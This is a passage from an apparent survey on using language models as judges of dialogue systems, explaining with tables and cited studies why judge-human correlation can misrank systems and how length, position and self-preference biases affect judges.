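A judge's scores can closely match human ratings of individual dialogues and still rank the systems in the wrong order. Suppose people rate 400 dialogues from each of two systems, A and B, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point within each system. One judge makes large random errors. A second is very precise but gives system B an extra 0.3 points, perhaps because B's replies are longer.

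| | People | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random error per dialogue | – | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Correlation with people over all dialogues | – | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Expected average for system A | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Expected average for system B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The noisy judge would rank A first about 99% of the time, because its errors largely cancel out over 400 dialogues. The biased judge wrongly ranks B first, and would do so more consistently with more dialogues.

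Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both good and bad rankings among judges that all had low agreement with people. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of single answers from Chatbot Arena, on which visitors had already voted. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and the last column follows from the published rank correlations:

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Pairs of systems in a different order |
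|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

The judge with a kappa of 0.30 produced almost the same ranking as people did, although a kappa that low would look like a failure in most validation studies. The smaller Claude model's preferences were also closer to the voters' than those of the two larger ones, but this doesn't show that its verdicts were more correct.

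In the 2025 competition, which used whole dialogues, all the automatic methods shared a bias towards the Mistral chatbot, which people ranked significantly lower. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge gave GPT's dialogues almost perfect scores on all seven criteria, but crowdworkers didn't. For most of the other models, its scores correlated with the crowdworkers' scores.

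As with repeated human evaluations, two rankings may correlate highly only because the systems differ widely. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which is about search engines, warns that a high correlation is weak evidence that a judge can make the comparisons developers usually want, such as between a few strong systems or between slightly different versions of one system.

Researchers should therefore calculate the judge's average error for each system separately. This takes a larger sample than most studies use. With 20 dialogues per system, as in *MultiTalk*, they could reliably detect a difference in average error between two systems only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the judge's errors.

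### Cheap and steady, but with shared errors

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a model judge. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested characters in a life simulation game on 32 criteria, such as handling conflict. The model judge took about 21 minutes, while a designer would need about an hour of focused work.

Language model judges can also be steadier than individual people. For 22 of 23 pairs of systems, 25 verdicts from Flash-Lite or Haiku were enough to reliably reach the same conclusion as the full set of human votes. For eight pairs, it took samples of 50 or more human votes to do the same. But about 11% to 22% of the judges' verdicts changed when Han and Kim swapped the order of the two answers, so they ran every comparison in both orders.

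A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

A second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the comparisons in which none of them called a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Shared bias could explain this, but so could noisy human labels. Each comparison had only one voter, so a careless vote would count against every judge that chose correctly. Han and Kim can't separate the two explanations, because that would require several people to vote on the same comparisons. A majority vote of all five judges also ranked the systems less accurately than the best single judge.

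Language-model judges may favour models from their own company, although the evidence is mixed. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured such models more than human voters did, while Haiku favoured them less. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, GPT-4o did not judge its own dialogues more favourably than others.

Language models used as judges also tend to prefer long answers, a known problem that *SIT-Eval* (2026) and other recent papers still list. It especially affects ratings of proactivity, because a longer reply has more room for suggestions. Researchers can test for this bias by comparing the judge's errors on short and long replies. But people often like length too, so agreement with human ratings doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased about length.

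Some failures never appear in the conversations a judge reads. When Ryu and colleagues gave a judge fixed records of the game, it found only 12 of 144 failures, partly because nobody had insulted the character or broken a promise. A judge that joined the game and created such situations found 87.

Researchers can also test judges on known faults, which avoids noisy ratings. *SIT-Eval* first tests its judge on dialogues with known outcomes. *RankJudge* (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of conversations in which one was clearly worse, and found that the weaker judges were much better at detecting some kinds of failure than other kinds. A judge that misses a planted contradiction will probably miss real ones, but passing such a test doesn't show that it can distinguish a welcome suggestion from an irritating one.
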